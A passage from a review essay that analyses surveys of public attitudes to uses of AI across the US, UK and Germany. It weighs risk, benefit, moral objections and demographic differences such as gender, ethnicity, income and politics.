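| Robot that lectures instead of a human teacher | 37% | 53% | 8% | 58% | 48% | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 35% | 63% | 21% | 40% | 44% | 4.05 | 3.68 |

The robot lecturer and AI customer service show a milder version of the contrast between the AI teacher and AI IT support. Both replace a human worker, yet they are 1.40 points apart. The formula accounts for 1.17 points of that gap, including 0.86 from unnaturalness and 0.25 from risk.

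Calling AI teachers "unnatural" can express a belief about their effects, as can the rule-based reasons in the open answers. A participant who thought that children learn badly without human contact may have chosen "unnatural" because it was the closest option. The choice therefore doesn't show that people reject AI teachers regardless of their effects.

If people penalised job loss separately, the formula should overestimate the acceptability of uses that replace workers. It does overestimate the item that mentions replacement outright by 0.37 points and AI in tedious roles by 0.31, compared with a typical error of about 0.2 for organisational uses. But it underestimates customer service and is almost exactly right about the robot lecturer. Its two largest overestimates are for air traffic control without human oversight (0.49) and decisions on eligibility for government benefits (0.47),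 where job loss is not the obvious worry. The errors are therefore at most weak evidence that people count job loss separately.

### Risk and benefit in Germany

*Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a similar design, found that ratings of risk and usefulness were nearly enough to predict whether an AI development was rated positive or negative overall. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI might do or be in ten years' time. Each person rated 15 of the statements on six-point scales, including how risky the development would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

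Perceived risk and benefit explained 96.5% of the variance in the average overall ratings. A difference in perceived benefit went with a larger difference in the overall rating than an equal difference in perceived risk did (coefficients of 0.672 and −0.490). The perceived likelihood of a development did not significantly predict its overall rating.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that risk and benefit are weaker predictors in their own survey because they asked about human decisions, which can be dishonest or unaccountable, whereas many of the German statements describe capabilities and outcomes. That is plausible, but the wording of the scales may matter as much. "Useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, and the averages on the two scales correlate at 0.90, so part of the 96.5% may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

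An overall positive or negative rating also doesn't directly measure acceptability. The worst-rated statement, at −66 on a scale from −100 to 100, was that criminals misuse AI. Nobody is proposing to permit that, so the rating doesn't help a regulator decide which uses to allow.

The German list does have one advantage for the question of social impact, which is that several statements name a social effect directly. Brauner and colleagues report these averages, among others:

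| In ten years, AI... | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| reduces our need for interpersonal relationships | −48.6 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −43.5 |
| divides society | −40.1 |
| destroys many jobs | −33.5 |
| threatens my professional future | −27.7 |
| teaches students | −12.4 |
| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | +18.1 |

People rated a loss of human relationships as worse than a loss of many jobs, and the loss of many jobs as worse than a threat to their own career. Their concern about AI's effects on society evidently goes beyond self-interest. But each of the first five statements presents the harm as having already happened, so the ratings show that people dislike loneliness and unemployment without showing that they think of either when they judge an AI teacher.

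The last row suggests that they sometimes don't. An AI companion for the elderly could easily replace human visitors, yet it was the second most positively rated of the 71 statements. In the American survey, relying on a robot to care for an elderly parent scored only 2.82 out of 7. The American item included personal hygiene and implied that the robot was doing the family's job, so the two samples may not disagree. Small changes in a description can move a use far up or down these rankings.

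Brauner and colleagues asked for a separate rating of harm to society but left it out of the analysis because it tracked perceived risk almost exactly. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which surveyed people in Germany and China on the same 71 statements, dropped the rating for the same reason.

### What people mean by risk in legal AI

A single rating of risk can't show what people are afraid of. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) examined these fears for two uses, legal consultation and mediation. In June 2025, 488 people in Germany, selected to match the population by age, gender and education, read a story in which a tenant with dirty tap water and a landlord who is slow to repair the pipes both consult an AI about their rights. At the courthouse, another AI helps them settle, and the tenant gets a month's free rent. Participants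 then described the risks and benefits of each use, said whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and explained their answer.

The most common risk for both uses was that the AI would make mistakes. This agrees with the answers about the AI lawyer in the United States, where functionality came up about twice as often as social impact. The lack of a human element, such as empathy, came second for mediation and third for consultation. Less common worries included a flood of lawsuits once anybody can draft a complaint. Some respondents feared that people skilled with AI would gain an advantage over others, and one objected to "allowing our abilities to atrophy". All of these would count simply as "risk" on the scales that Brauner and colleagues used, although better engineering would mainly help with the mistakes.

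People also drew opposite conclusions from the same considerations. Some thought AI would be more neutral than a judge, while others thought a party could manipulate it with a one-sided story. Some expected cheaper access to justice for people who can't afford a lawyer, while others expected those people to rely on bad advice. Many approved only if a lawyer or judge checked the result.

On average, participants leaned slightly towards the view that the benefits outweigh the risks, with scores of 3.29 out of 5 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation. The scores are nearly equal even though, as Kieslich and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act treats mediation as high-risk and consultation as limited-risk. Participants either didn't share the lawmakers' view that the risks differ or didn't notice the difference in a story that combined the two uses.

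These verdicts are milder than those in the other two surveys, where Brauner and colleagues' respondents gave AI that administers justice −43.3 and Eriksson and colleagues' respondents gave AI judges in small claims and civil disputes 2.64 out of 7. The story probably accounts for much of the difference. Its stakes were low, it ended well, and both parties had to agree to the settlement, so the AI never imposed anything. The question was also different. Somebody can believe that the benefits of an AI judge outweigh its risks and still find it unacceptable, perhaps because they think only a person should pass judgment on another. The three extra qualities in the American survey matter because people judge acceptability on more than risks and benefits.

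Kieslich and colleagues also used age, education, politics, knowledge of AI and several other traits to try to predict which individuals would accept the risks. These traits explained about 11% of the variance, and the strongest predictor was a belief that AI systems are fair. The figure is lower than 91.4% and 96.5% partly because the model didn't include the risks and benefits that people had named, and partly because the average opinion of a use is much easier to predict than one person's opinion.

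### Experience with AI and acceptability

People who have used AI more also tend to find more uses of it acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues asked participants how much personal experience they had of AI, from none to extensive, and compared the answers with how accepting each person was. They adjusted for which 12 uses each person judged. The correlation was 0.22, or about 5% of the variance between people.

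Experience with a particular use was often a better predictor of acceptance. The correlation between having experience of a use and finding it acceptable was 0.34 for a typical personal use and 0.21 for a typical organisational use. The uses that participants knew best, such as AI help with office tasks, were also among the most accepted.

People with experience of a use were more likely to call it beneficial and less likely to call it risky, dishonest or unnatural. Using a mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that perceptions of the five qualities account for 43.9% of the link between experience and acceptability on average, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 58%.

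The abstract of the journal version, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (2026), describes this as a mechanism of attitude change, in which experience raises acceptance "by improving perceptions of its moral qualities". The survey can't establish that because it questioned each person only once, and the results would look much the same if people tried the uses they already approved of. For example, someone who sees no harm in AI financial advice is more likely to ask for it. A mediation analysis doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes the order of cause and effect.

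Eriksson and colleagues point out that the link also holds for organisational uses, such as automated complaint handling, which people often encounter without choosing to. This is a reasonable argument that choice doesn't explain the whole link. But the link is weaker for organisational uses than for personal ones, as one would expect if choice explains part of it.

Some of the correlation may also come from how people answer surveys. The average experience score for AI decisions on nuclear launches was 1.25 on a scale that starts at 1, although it is hard to see how any participant could have had such experience. People who tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content would report more experience and more acceptance, which would create a correlation between the two.

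In the German legal survey, neither knowledge of AI nor frequent use of generative AI significantly predicted whether people thought the benefits outweighed the risks. This isn't a straightforward contradiction, because the model also adjusted for the belief that AI is fair. If using AI makes people think it fairer, that adjustment would hide part of the effect of use. To find out whether experience changes people's views, researchers would have to randomly choose who gets access to an AI use, or question the same people before and after they start using it.

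## Studies that ask whether objections would survive better AI

Eriksson and colleagues found that people tend to reject uses of AI they call unnatural, but their study could not show whether people would still reject those uses if the AI worked better. Some researchers test this by asking people to imagine that it does. Better effects should change the minds of people who reject a use because of its effects, but not of those who object on principle.

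Whether objections would survive better AI matters for guardrails, because guardrails can change what an AI does to people but not the fact that a machine is doing the job. A clinic could test an AI therapist for years, have a psychologist read its transcripts and promise not to dismiss any staff, and someone who thinks only a person should counsel the bereaved would still object. Only a rule that keeps the job for people would satisfy them.

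Two North American research teams have tested whether objections to AI would persist if it improved, and their results sound contradictory. One team concluded that most resistance to AI comes from doubts about its performance. The other concluded that most opponents would not change their minds whatever its benefits.

### Support for automating 940 occupations

*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, surveyed 2,357 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations from a list of 940 and rated them, giving 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

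Participants said whether AI should assist workers with the core tasks of the job, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They answered once for AI with its current capabilities and once for an imagined AI. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) quotes the paper's description of this imagined AI, which "can outperform humans in core tasks in this job" and costs much less.

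The share of occupations in which a majority supported automation rose from 30% with current AI to 58% with the imagined AI. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reprinted by SUFE, a Shanghai university, reports near-universal support for AI as an assistant in both cases, at 94% and nearly 96%. The article describes these two figures as shares of respondents, but they are probably shares of occupations, like the automation figures.

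Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance that fade as AI improves. The rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. With only about 25 raters, a few answers can decide whether an occupation has a majority, so some occupations are probably misclassified. But such random errors tend to pull both percentages towards 50, which would make the rise look smaller than it is. A greater concern is that the same people answered both questions. People who are asked the same question again about a better AI can guess that the researchers expect a different answer.

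The imagined AI would also probably increase job loss, since employers have a strong reason to replace people with a machine that does the job better and for much less money. Support rose anyway, which suggests that fear of job loss doesn't determine the majority's view of many occupations. But the survey can't show what people would think of an AI that performed well and put nobody out of work.

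### Occupations that people consider off limits

Friis and Riley measured objections of principle with a separate scale of moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in an occupation is wrong however well it performs. Participants responded to seven statements, including one that machines should never be allowed to do the job, whatever progress AI makes, and another about feeling betrayed if they discovered that someone was using AI in it. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average was above 4, the neutral midpoint.

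About 12% of the occupations met this standard, or roughly 113 of the 940. These are some of the highest and lowest scores:

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
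| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the protected occupations have caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership in common. That fits the childcare workers and the low approval of AI teachers in the open-answer survey, but it doesn't fit athletes very well. People watch a race to see what humans can do, so a machine that runs faster than any human hasn't done a sprinter's job better. For athletes, the instruction to imagine an AI that outperforms people hardly makes sense, and a high score may reflect that more than moral disgust.

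The 12% is probably an underestimate. If answers typically vary by about 1.8 points around the average, which would be ordinary for a seven-point scale, the margin of error with 25 raters is about 0.7, and an occupation would need an average of roughly 4.7 to qualify. A larger survey would have a smaller margin of error, so it would find more occupations that lean towards repugnance. The figure also counts each job title once, however many people do the job.

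The headline figures also leave a large group of occupations unexplained. About 42% lack majority support even with the imagined AI, including nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers, but only 12% are morally repugnant. So for at least 30% of occupations, most people did not support an AI that was better and cheaper, even though their average score didn't show that they thought it wrong in itself. Some may not have believed in the imagined AI, understandably in the case of a nuclear reactor. Others may have worried about the effects on workers or society, a concern that doesn't fit a simple contrast between performance and principle. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a short summary of the research, therefore goes further than the figures justify when it attributes resistance to doubts about feasibility and not to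 ethical objections about devaluing human labour.

People can also object to automating an occupation but accept AI assistance in it. If majorities support AI assistance in nearly 96% of occupations, only about 4% lack that support, so at least roughly two-thirds of the 12% considered repugnant to automate must have it. Many people who would never accept an AI priest apparently don't mind if a priest uses AI. Requiring a person to stay in charge could therefore meet many objections that better performance can't.

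People draw similar lines within their own jobs. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they give to generative AI and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A woman in marketing would use it to extend an existing promotional image, but thought that making an entire show poster with it took away the integrity of art. These decisions are about their own use, so they don't show what these people would allow others to do. But they suggest that asking about whole occupations is too coarse a way to find objections of principle, since one person can accept AI for one task and object on ethical grounds to using it for a closely related one.

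Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to protect from AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionate shares of White workers and women. They warn that public resistance could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality, while somewhat reducing gender inequality.

### Opponents who say that benefits would not change their view

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues, 2026) examines how many opponents of AI hold moralised views that no benefit would change.

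The researchers began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, which are both known for provoking moral opposition. Another version of the paper reports that moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These findings show that AI had become a moral subject in the press, but they don't measure how many readers object to it.

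Michael Inzlicht and other researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most opponents said their view would stay the same even if "the benefits grew and the risks shrank", as Inzlicht paraphrases it in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026). The researchers call this consequence insensitivity. Most opponents also showed two other signs of moral conviction: quantity insensitivity (thinking that a little of something is as wrong as a lot) and universalism (thinking it wrong everywhere, whatever the local people believe).

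The pattern varied by use. In an early version of the paper, which covered four uses, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the possible risks and benefits. Chatbots were the exception. They are also the use people were most likely to have tried, though with only four uses this could be a coincidence.

These figures put rough limits on how common fixed opposition is. If more than half the opponents of the least popular use are immovable, those immovable opponents make up 22% to 44% of the public. For the least opposed use, the same calculation gives 3% to 6%. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, an article on public views of gene editing, cites a 2016 study in which 45% of an American sample opposed genetic modification whatever its consequences. AI may be as moralised in the headlines as genetic modification, but fewer people seem to oppose AI unconditionally.

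Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying attitude explained people's answers about the different uses better than a separate attitude to each use did. People who moralised AI art tended to moralise AI lawyers too. The researchers see this as a general moral sentiment rather than a set of judgments about particular risks and benefits. But distrust of AI companies, or a belief that AI erodes human contact wherever it is used, could produce the same pattern. A general attitude also helps explain why some people are more hostile to AI than others more than it explains why some uses meet more hostility than others, and the range from 6% to 44% suggests that the use matters too.

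In the last study, the researchers re-recruited earlier participants after 75 and 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) in participants' earlier moralisation scores was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use. Many survey answers about hypothetical situations don't predict later behaviour, so this is good evidence that the scores capture something real and fairly lasting. It doesn't establish that moral conviction caused the refusals, because people who moralise AI may also trust it less or have less practice with it. The task also measured participants' acceptance of AI rather than its acceptability.

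### How both findings can be true

Friis and Riley counted occupations, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues counted opponents, so both findings can be true. Suppose 100 people judge whether AI should take over a certain job. With today's AI, 45 are in favour and 55 against. When they imagine a better and cheaper AI, 15 of the opponents change their minds. The job now has a majority of 60 to 40, so Friis and Riley would count it among the occupations where doubts about performance seemed to be the obstacle. But Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues would find that most opponents hadn't moved, because 40 of the original 55, or 73%, still object.

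The count of occupations is more useful to a government that wants to know which uses a majority would tolerate. But a use can win a majority and still face a large minority who will never accept it, so the count of opponents is a better warning for a company that expects opposition to fade as its product improves.

The two teams also asked about different things. Art and romantic companionship are close to the occupations that Friis and Riley found to be protected, such as artists and therapists, but their list of 940 occupations also includes hundreds that few people have strong feelings about. Friis and Riley's imagined AI was only better and cheaper, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked about benefits and risks in general, which could include risks to society. That question is more relevant to perceived social impact if participants thought of social harms when they read it.

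The form of a question may also affect the answers. Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence saying what would make them switch their view. Only 7% of the answers fitted none of the three categories, so few people seem to have insisted that nothing would change their mind. Perhaps people readily call their view unconditional when a survey offers that option, but can think of a condition when they have to write one down. If so, closed questions overstate how fixed opposition is. Sentence completion could instead understate it by pressing people to invent a condition they don't hold. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to the two formats.

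### Whether the harms people cite are their real reasons

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed participants' explanations and found that people with moralised views of AI usually defend them in practical terms. The reasons people give in a study may therefore not fully explain their views. If someone says that AI art is bad because it takes illustrators' jobs, but also says that no reduction in risk would change their mind, then the lost jobs can't be their only reason for objecting. The early version of the paper went further and suggested that moral attitudes come first, "shaping later rationalizations about its impact on people and society". On this view, people believe that a use will damage society because they already reject it, and perceived social impact explains much less than it seems to.

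Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, offer a motive for such rationalisation. They argue that AI threatens the income and status of writers, artists and academics, who then use whatever argument against it is available. Their main example is the environment. By their figures, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes a year for everything else an average American does. They say worry about data centres spiked only after AI had become unpopular for other reasons. They also use a thought experiment to test the charge that AI companies stole artists' work. An equally capable AI that had learned nothing from any artist would compete with artists just as much, so in their view the harm to art has nothing to do with theft.

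Kumar and colleagues concede that a suspect motive doesn't refute any of these arguments. They add that the critics are experts on the institutions that AI may be damaging and have a stake in them, which could sharpen their judgment as well as distort it. The concerns that Kumar and colleagues take seriously include mass unemployment, loss of skills and attachment to chatbots at the expense of real relationships. These are close to what survey participants mean by social impact. So even if the case for rationalisation is right about water and electricity, it may not apply to the concerns that matter most here.

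People who say "nothing would change my mind" may also still object because of the harms they cited, since a person can have several reasons that are each enough. A father might reject an AI childminder because it could miss an accident and because he thinks small children need to be with people. If engineers fix the first problem, he will still say no, even though he was sincere about both. Consequence insensitivity shows only that a cited harm isn't necessary to someone's verdict.

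Some participants may also not believe the hypothetical. Asked to imagine that the risks have shrunk, they may wonder who measured them and whether anyone would detect the remaining ones. Research on gene editing has found such doubts alongside objections of principle. In *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?* (2019), 38% of the opposition involved an objection to genetic modification of any kind, usually a moral one. But some of the people who objected gave a practical reason. One wrote, "I don't believe that all the consequences are well known". A person like this would seem firmly opposed in a survey but might change their mind after twenty years without an accident. Staged release could persuade such people by building a safety record they can judge.

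Supporters' answers to hypothetical questions are also open to doubt. In the article that SUFE reprinted, Riley warns that people may be less comfortable with automation once it starts to happen. He and Friis didn't ask participants about their own occupations. Some of the support behind the 58% figure may therefore be as fragile as some of the opposition.

Others may accept the hypothetical and still object for considered reasons. Many people would oppose the sale of votes even if it led to better governments, and few would take this as proof that they are rationalising. *Don't let the AI in* describes a 1979 article in which the philosopher James Moor argued that people should not delegate decisions about ultimate values and goals to computers, because values are human creations and humans should answer for them. This principle would exclude even a flawless AI from such decisions, and it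 might also explain the high scores for judges and clergy.

Inzlicht co-wrote *Against Frictionless AI* (2026), which argues that AI can take away what makes thinking, writing and social life worthwhile by removing the effort, according to the notes for the Decoding the Gurus podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (2026). This kind of objection gets stronger as AI gets better. He is harsher about moralised opposition, which he says makes people ignore evidence and treat an empirical question as settled. His introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, describes a more open position, in which she grants that rule-based opposition to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

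Psychologists call a choice a taboo trade-off when people find it so repugnant that they refuse to make it. Somebody who says that no benefit could justify an AI companion for a lonely parent may be refusing to weigh the parent's care against any benefit, rather than predicting that they would still object if the companion turned out to help.

A better test would remove one harm at a time and measure how much each judgment changes. Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment in May that comes close to this, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*. They planned to randomly assign about 1,500 American adults to scenarios such as autonomous weapons or AI judges, with or without human oversight. They also planned to find each person's switching point, the smallest improvement that would win their support. Participants would also make a donation decision with real money at stake, which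 gives them a reason to answer honestly. The possible improvements are better performance, more equal treatment and lower costs. None of these would give a displaced worker a new job or a child a human teacher, so people who object on those grounds could seem impossible to persuade in this experiment as well.

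## Population surveys of who objects and to which uses

Some people in the American survey by Eriksson and colleagues judged AI more strictly than others, and population surveys are large enough to show which groups are stricter. Women and people on low incomes are generally more critical of AI, while ethnicity and politics matter a great deal for some uses and hardly at all for others. It is harder to establish why these groups differ, and in several cases the obvious explanation doesn't fit the figures.

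### Gender and the use of generative AI

In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue that women use generative AI less than men partly because they give more weight to its risks for society. They analysed 9,172 responses from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of a nationally representative UK government survey. They report that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. These figures can't be averages for the two years, because they are higher than the appendix's figures for either year (14.3% and 9.7% in 2023, 20.4% and 14.7% in 2024). All of these figures measure use, so they are evidence of acceptance rather than acceptability.

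Among people who considered AI a risk to mental health, the gap between men and women was 16.8 points. The appendix puts it at 19.5 and gives the share of frequent users in each group in 2024:

| Risk that people see in AI | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
| Mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| Data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
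| Job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |

The gap is wide among people worried about mental health because the worried men used AI far more than other men. The worried women used it almost as often as women in general, so the worry does not seem to deter them. Concern about the climate went with more use among both sexes. Among women, only worries about privacy and jobs went with less use, by about three points each. Perhaps men who use chatbots a lot have seen more of the harm chatbots can do to people, or men who follow AI closely both use it and read about its dangers.

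The largest gap in the paper, 45.7 points, is among people who worry about mental health and say they understand AI well. The researchers left out only combinations with fewer than 50 people, so this group may be small, and its gap is the most extreme of many. Among people who worry about both mental health and jobs, the gap is only 6.0 points, which is hard to explain if concern about society keeps women away from AI.

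To compare these worries with other explanations, Stephany and Duszynski built a risk index. It is the share of the four risks in the table that a respondent sees in AI, so somebody who names jobs and privacy scores 0.5. The average is about 0.20, so respondents named fewer than one risk on average. Going by the group sizes in the appendix, jobs made up nearly half of all the risks named in 2024 and mental health only about an eighth. The index therefore mostly reflects worries other than mental health, which has the widest gender gap. It also includes privacy, which Mun and colleagues count as functionality and not as social impact.

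The researchers then used random forests to predict who was a frequent user. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each sorting people by a series of questions, such as whether they have a degree or score above 0.25 on the risk index. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the forest combines their predictions. The researchers trained separate forests for women and men in three age groups and measured how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Among people aged 18 to 35, the risk index ranked second for women and fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it ranked first for both, and among those over 50, it ranked first for women and second for men.

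However, a factor's importance in a random forest doesn't show the direction of the association. The index would rank highly whether worried people used AI less or, like the men who worried about mental health, used it more. The forests also weren't very accurate. Given one frequent user and one other person, they would correctly identify the frequent user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

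The last piece of evidence is a matched comparison. The government surveyed different people each year, so Stephany and Duszynski could not track changes in any one person's optimism. Instead, they paired people from 2023 with people from 2024 who had the same gender, age, education and occupation. They then compared pairs in which the 2024 person was more optimistic about AI's effect on society with the other pairs. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 woman used AI more than her 2023 match in 34% of the pairs where she was more optimistic and 14% of the other pairs. For men, the figures were 38% and 22%.

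Higher optimism was associated with a 20-point difference for women and a 16-point difference for men. Only the difference for women was statistically significant, but the two are too close to be good evidence that optimism matters more to women. The contrast was clearer for self-rated knowledge of AI, which was associated with a 27-point difference for men and a 13-point difference for women.

Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that these findings don't prove cause. The paired people are strangers who may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, and finding a chatbot useful may make someone more optimistic. They also argue that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real harms, in which case the remedy is to make AI safer, not to make women more enthusiastic about it. They may well be right, but only if the worry came before the hesitation, and their data can't show which came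 first.

### Gender, discrimination and knowledge of AI in judgments of acceptability

Mun and colleagues measured acceptability directly, but in only 197 people. With other personal traits held fixed, participants who weren't men scored 0.29 lower than men on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about 15 fewer approvals per hundred people. For labour-replacement uses, the difference was 0.48, or 24 fewer approvals per hundred, which is nearly as large as the gap between the labour and health sets of uses. They reported no significant difference for health uses alone.

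Self-interest could explain why the gender gap appears where jobs are at stake. Stephany and Duszynski cite research showing that women hold a disproportionate share of the clerical and other office jobs most exposed to AI. But Mun and colleagues didn't publish the gap for each job, so it isn't known whether women object most to automating work that women mostly do, such as teaching young children.

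Participants who often experienced discrimination in everyday life also approved less of labour-replacement uses (−0.36, or 18 fewer per hundred). This result is less secure because the researchers tested many traits and published only the significant ones, and a few such results will usually turn up by chance. The discrimination coefficient is only twice its standard error, compared with more than four times for the gender coefficient for labour uses.

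Each step up in how often people used generative AI was associated with about seven more approvals per hundred for both labour and health uses, but each step up in knowledge of AI ethics was associated with two or three fewer (coefficients of −0.04 for labour and −0.05 for health). The text of the paper gives −0.23 for AI ethics, but that figure comes from the verdicts weighted by confidence.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found a similar split when they reviewed surveys from North America and Europe in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but they can also worry more about particular risks. Teaching people about AI therefore won't necessarily make them more accepting of it, since much depends on what they learn.

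### Which uses worry the British public

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, a 2025 report written with the Alan Turing Institute, covers eight specific uses. The researchers surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They recruited extra people from groups that surveys often miss, then weighted the answers to match the population. For each use, respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning it was, then ticked their specific worries on a list. The report gives both ratings in full for six uses:

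| Use | See it as beneficial | Concerned | Worried about job cuts | Most common worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 42% | Police rely on it too heavily (57%) |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% | 42% | Users think less for themselves (66%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | 53% | Patients lose human contact (82%) |
| Deciding who gets welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | 45% | Officers rely on it too heavily; it ignores individual circumstances (60% each) |
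| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | 54% | Unreliable (69%) |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | 41% | Isolation, as people lose human contact (68%) |

Worry about job cuts differs little between popular and unpopular uses. It was lowest for mental health chatbots, which the fewest people saw as beneficial, and almost as low for police facial recognition, which the most people saw as beneficial. Similarly, people mentioned social impact about equally often in their answers about AI IT support and AI teachers, but reached nearly opposite verdicts on the two.

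Loss of human contact looks like a better guide, since it was the top worry for both uses that involve care. But respondents could choose it only for those two uses, so the survey can't show how many would have chosen it for welfare decisions. While 82% worried about lost contact with robotic care assistants, 55% saw the assistants as beneficial, so many people must have held both views.

For nearly all eight uses, men were more likely than women to think the benefits outweighed their concerns. The American results point in the same direction, but this sample was much larger and more representative.

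### Ethnicity

The clearest ethnic difference is over police use of facial recognition, which concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the whole public. The survey included 198 Black and 433 Asian people, so the margins of error are at least 7 and 5 points, and sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps of 18 and 13 points.

A likely reason is that the technology has made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites evidence that police use of it disproportionately affects people of colour. But expectations of error explain only part of the gap. About 62% of Black and 61% of Asian respondents (66% and 62% in the report's summary) worried that the system would lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public. For Black respondents, that difference is less than half as large as the difference in overall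 concern. People who agree that a system will sometimes accuse the innocent can still differ over how much this matters, because some of them are more likely to be accused.

General distrust of AI can't explain these results. About 80% of both Black and Asian respondents saw large language models as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. In the American survey by Mun and colleagues, Asian participants were also more likely than White participants to approve of labour-replacement uses, by about 20 percentage points.

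Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, analysed the same British answers for the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen)'s British Social Attitudes series, so their results are not independent confirmation. They calculated a net score between −3 and 3 by subtracting each person's concern from the benefit that person saw. Black respondents scored police facial recognition 0.36 lower, and Asian respondents 0.39 lower, than other people of similar age, income, education, digital skills and political views. Black respondents scored language models 0.69 higher.

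The Ada Lovelace Institute's own regression adjusted for other traits, including whether people think technology makes society better, and found no significant gap for Black respondents. With 198 people, a result close to the significance threshold can easily fall on either side of it. The extra adjustment may also hide part of what the researchers wanted to measure. If unfair treatment by the police has made someone doubt that technology improves society, adjusting for that doubt removes some of the effect of the unfair treatment.

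Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about the use of AI in welfare decisions, compared with 59% of the public. Sippy and colleagues found no significant ethnic difference in net scores for this use after their adjustments, so income or politics may account for part of the gap.

### Income and digital skills

People with household incomes above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, gave all eight uses higher net scores than otherwise similar poorer people did. The difference was largest for welfare decisions, at 0.35 points. One plausible reason is that a mistake by such a system could cost a poorer household its income.

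But the difference was also 0.27 for detecting cancer on scans and 0.26 for driverless cars, where people on low incomes have no such obvious reason to expect more harm. Most of the income gap therefore seems to reflect a general attitude to AI, perhaps because people on low incomes doubt that its benefits will reach them. Concerns specific to welfare add at most a small amount.

People who are less positive about AI are not necessarily more worried about it. Sippy and colleagues write that people on low incomes are more concerned about all eight uses, yet the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that 42% of them were concerned about language models, compared with 47% of the public. The pattern is stronger among people with few digital skills, of whom 41% saw language models as beneficial (against 63%) and 38% were concerned (against 47%). Many of them seem to have no firm opinion of a technology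 they know little about, so it would be a mistake to count them as opponents.

### Politics in Britain and the United States

Sippy and colleagues also compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. The next table gives the two groups' net scores and how many more people on the left than on the right ticked two particular worries.

| Use | Left | Right | Extra worry on the left: job losses | Extra worry on the left: discrimination |
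|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare decisions | −0.6 | 0.2 | 12 points | 15 points |
| Police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9 points | 15 points |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 9 points | 11 points |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | 15 points | 8 points |
| Cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | not asked | 10 points |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 11 points | not asked |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 18 points | 4 points |
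| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 13 points | 5 points |

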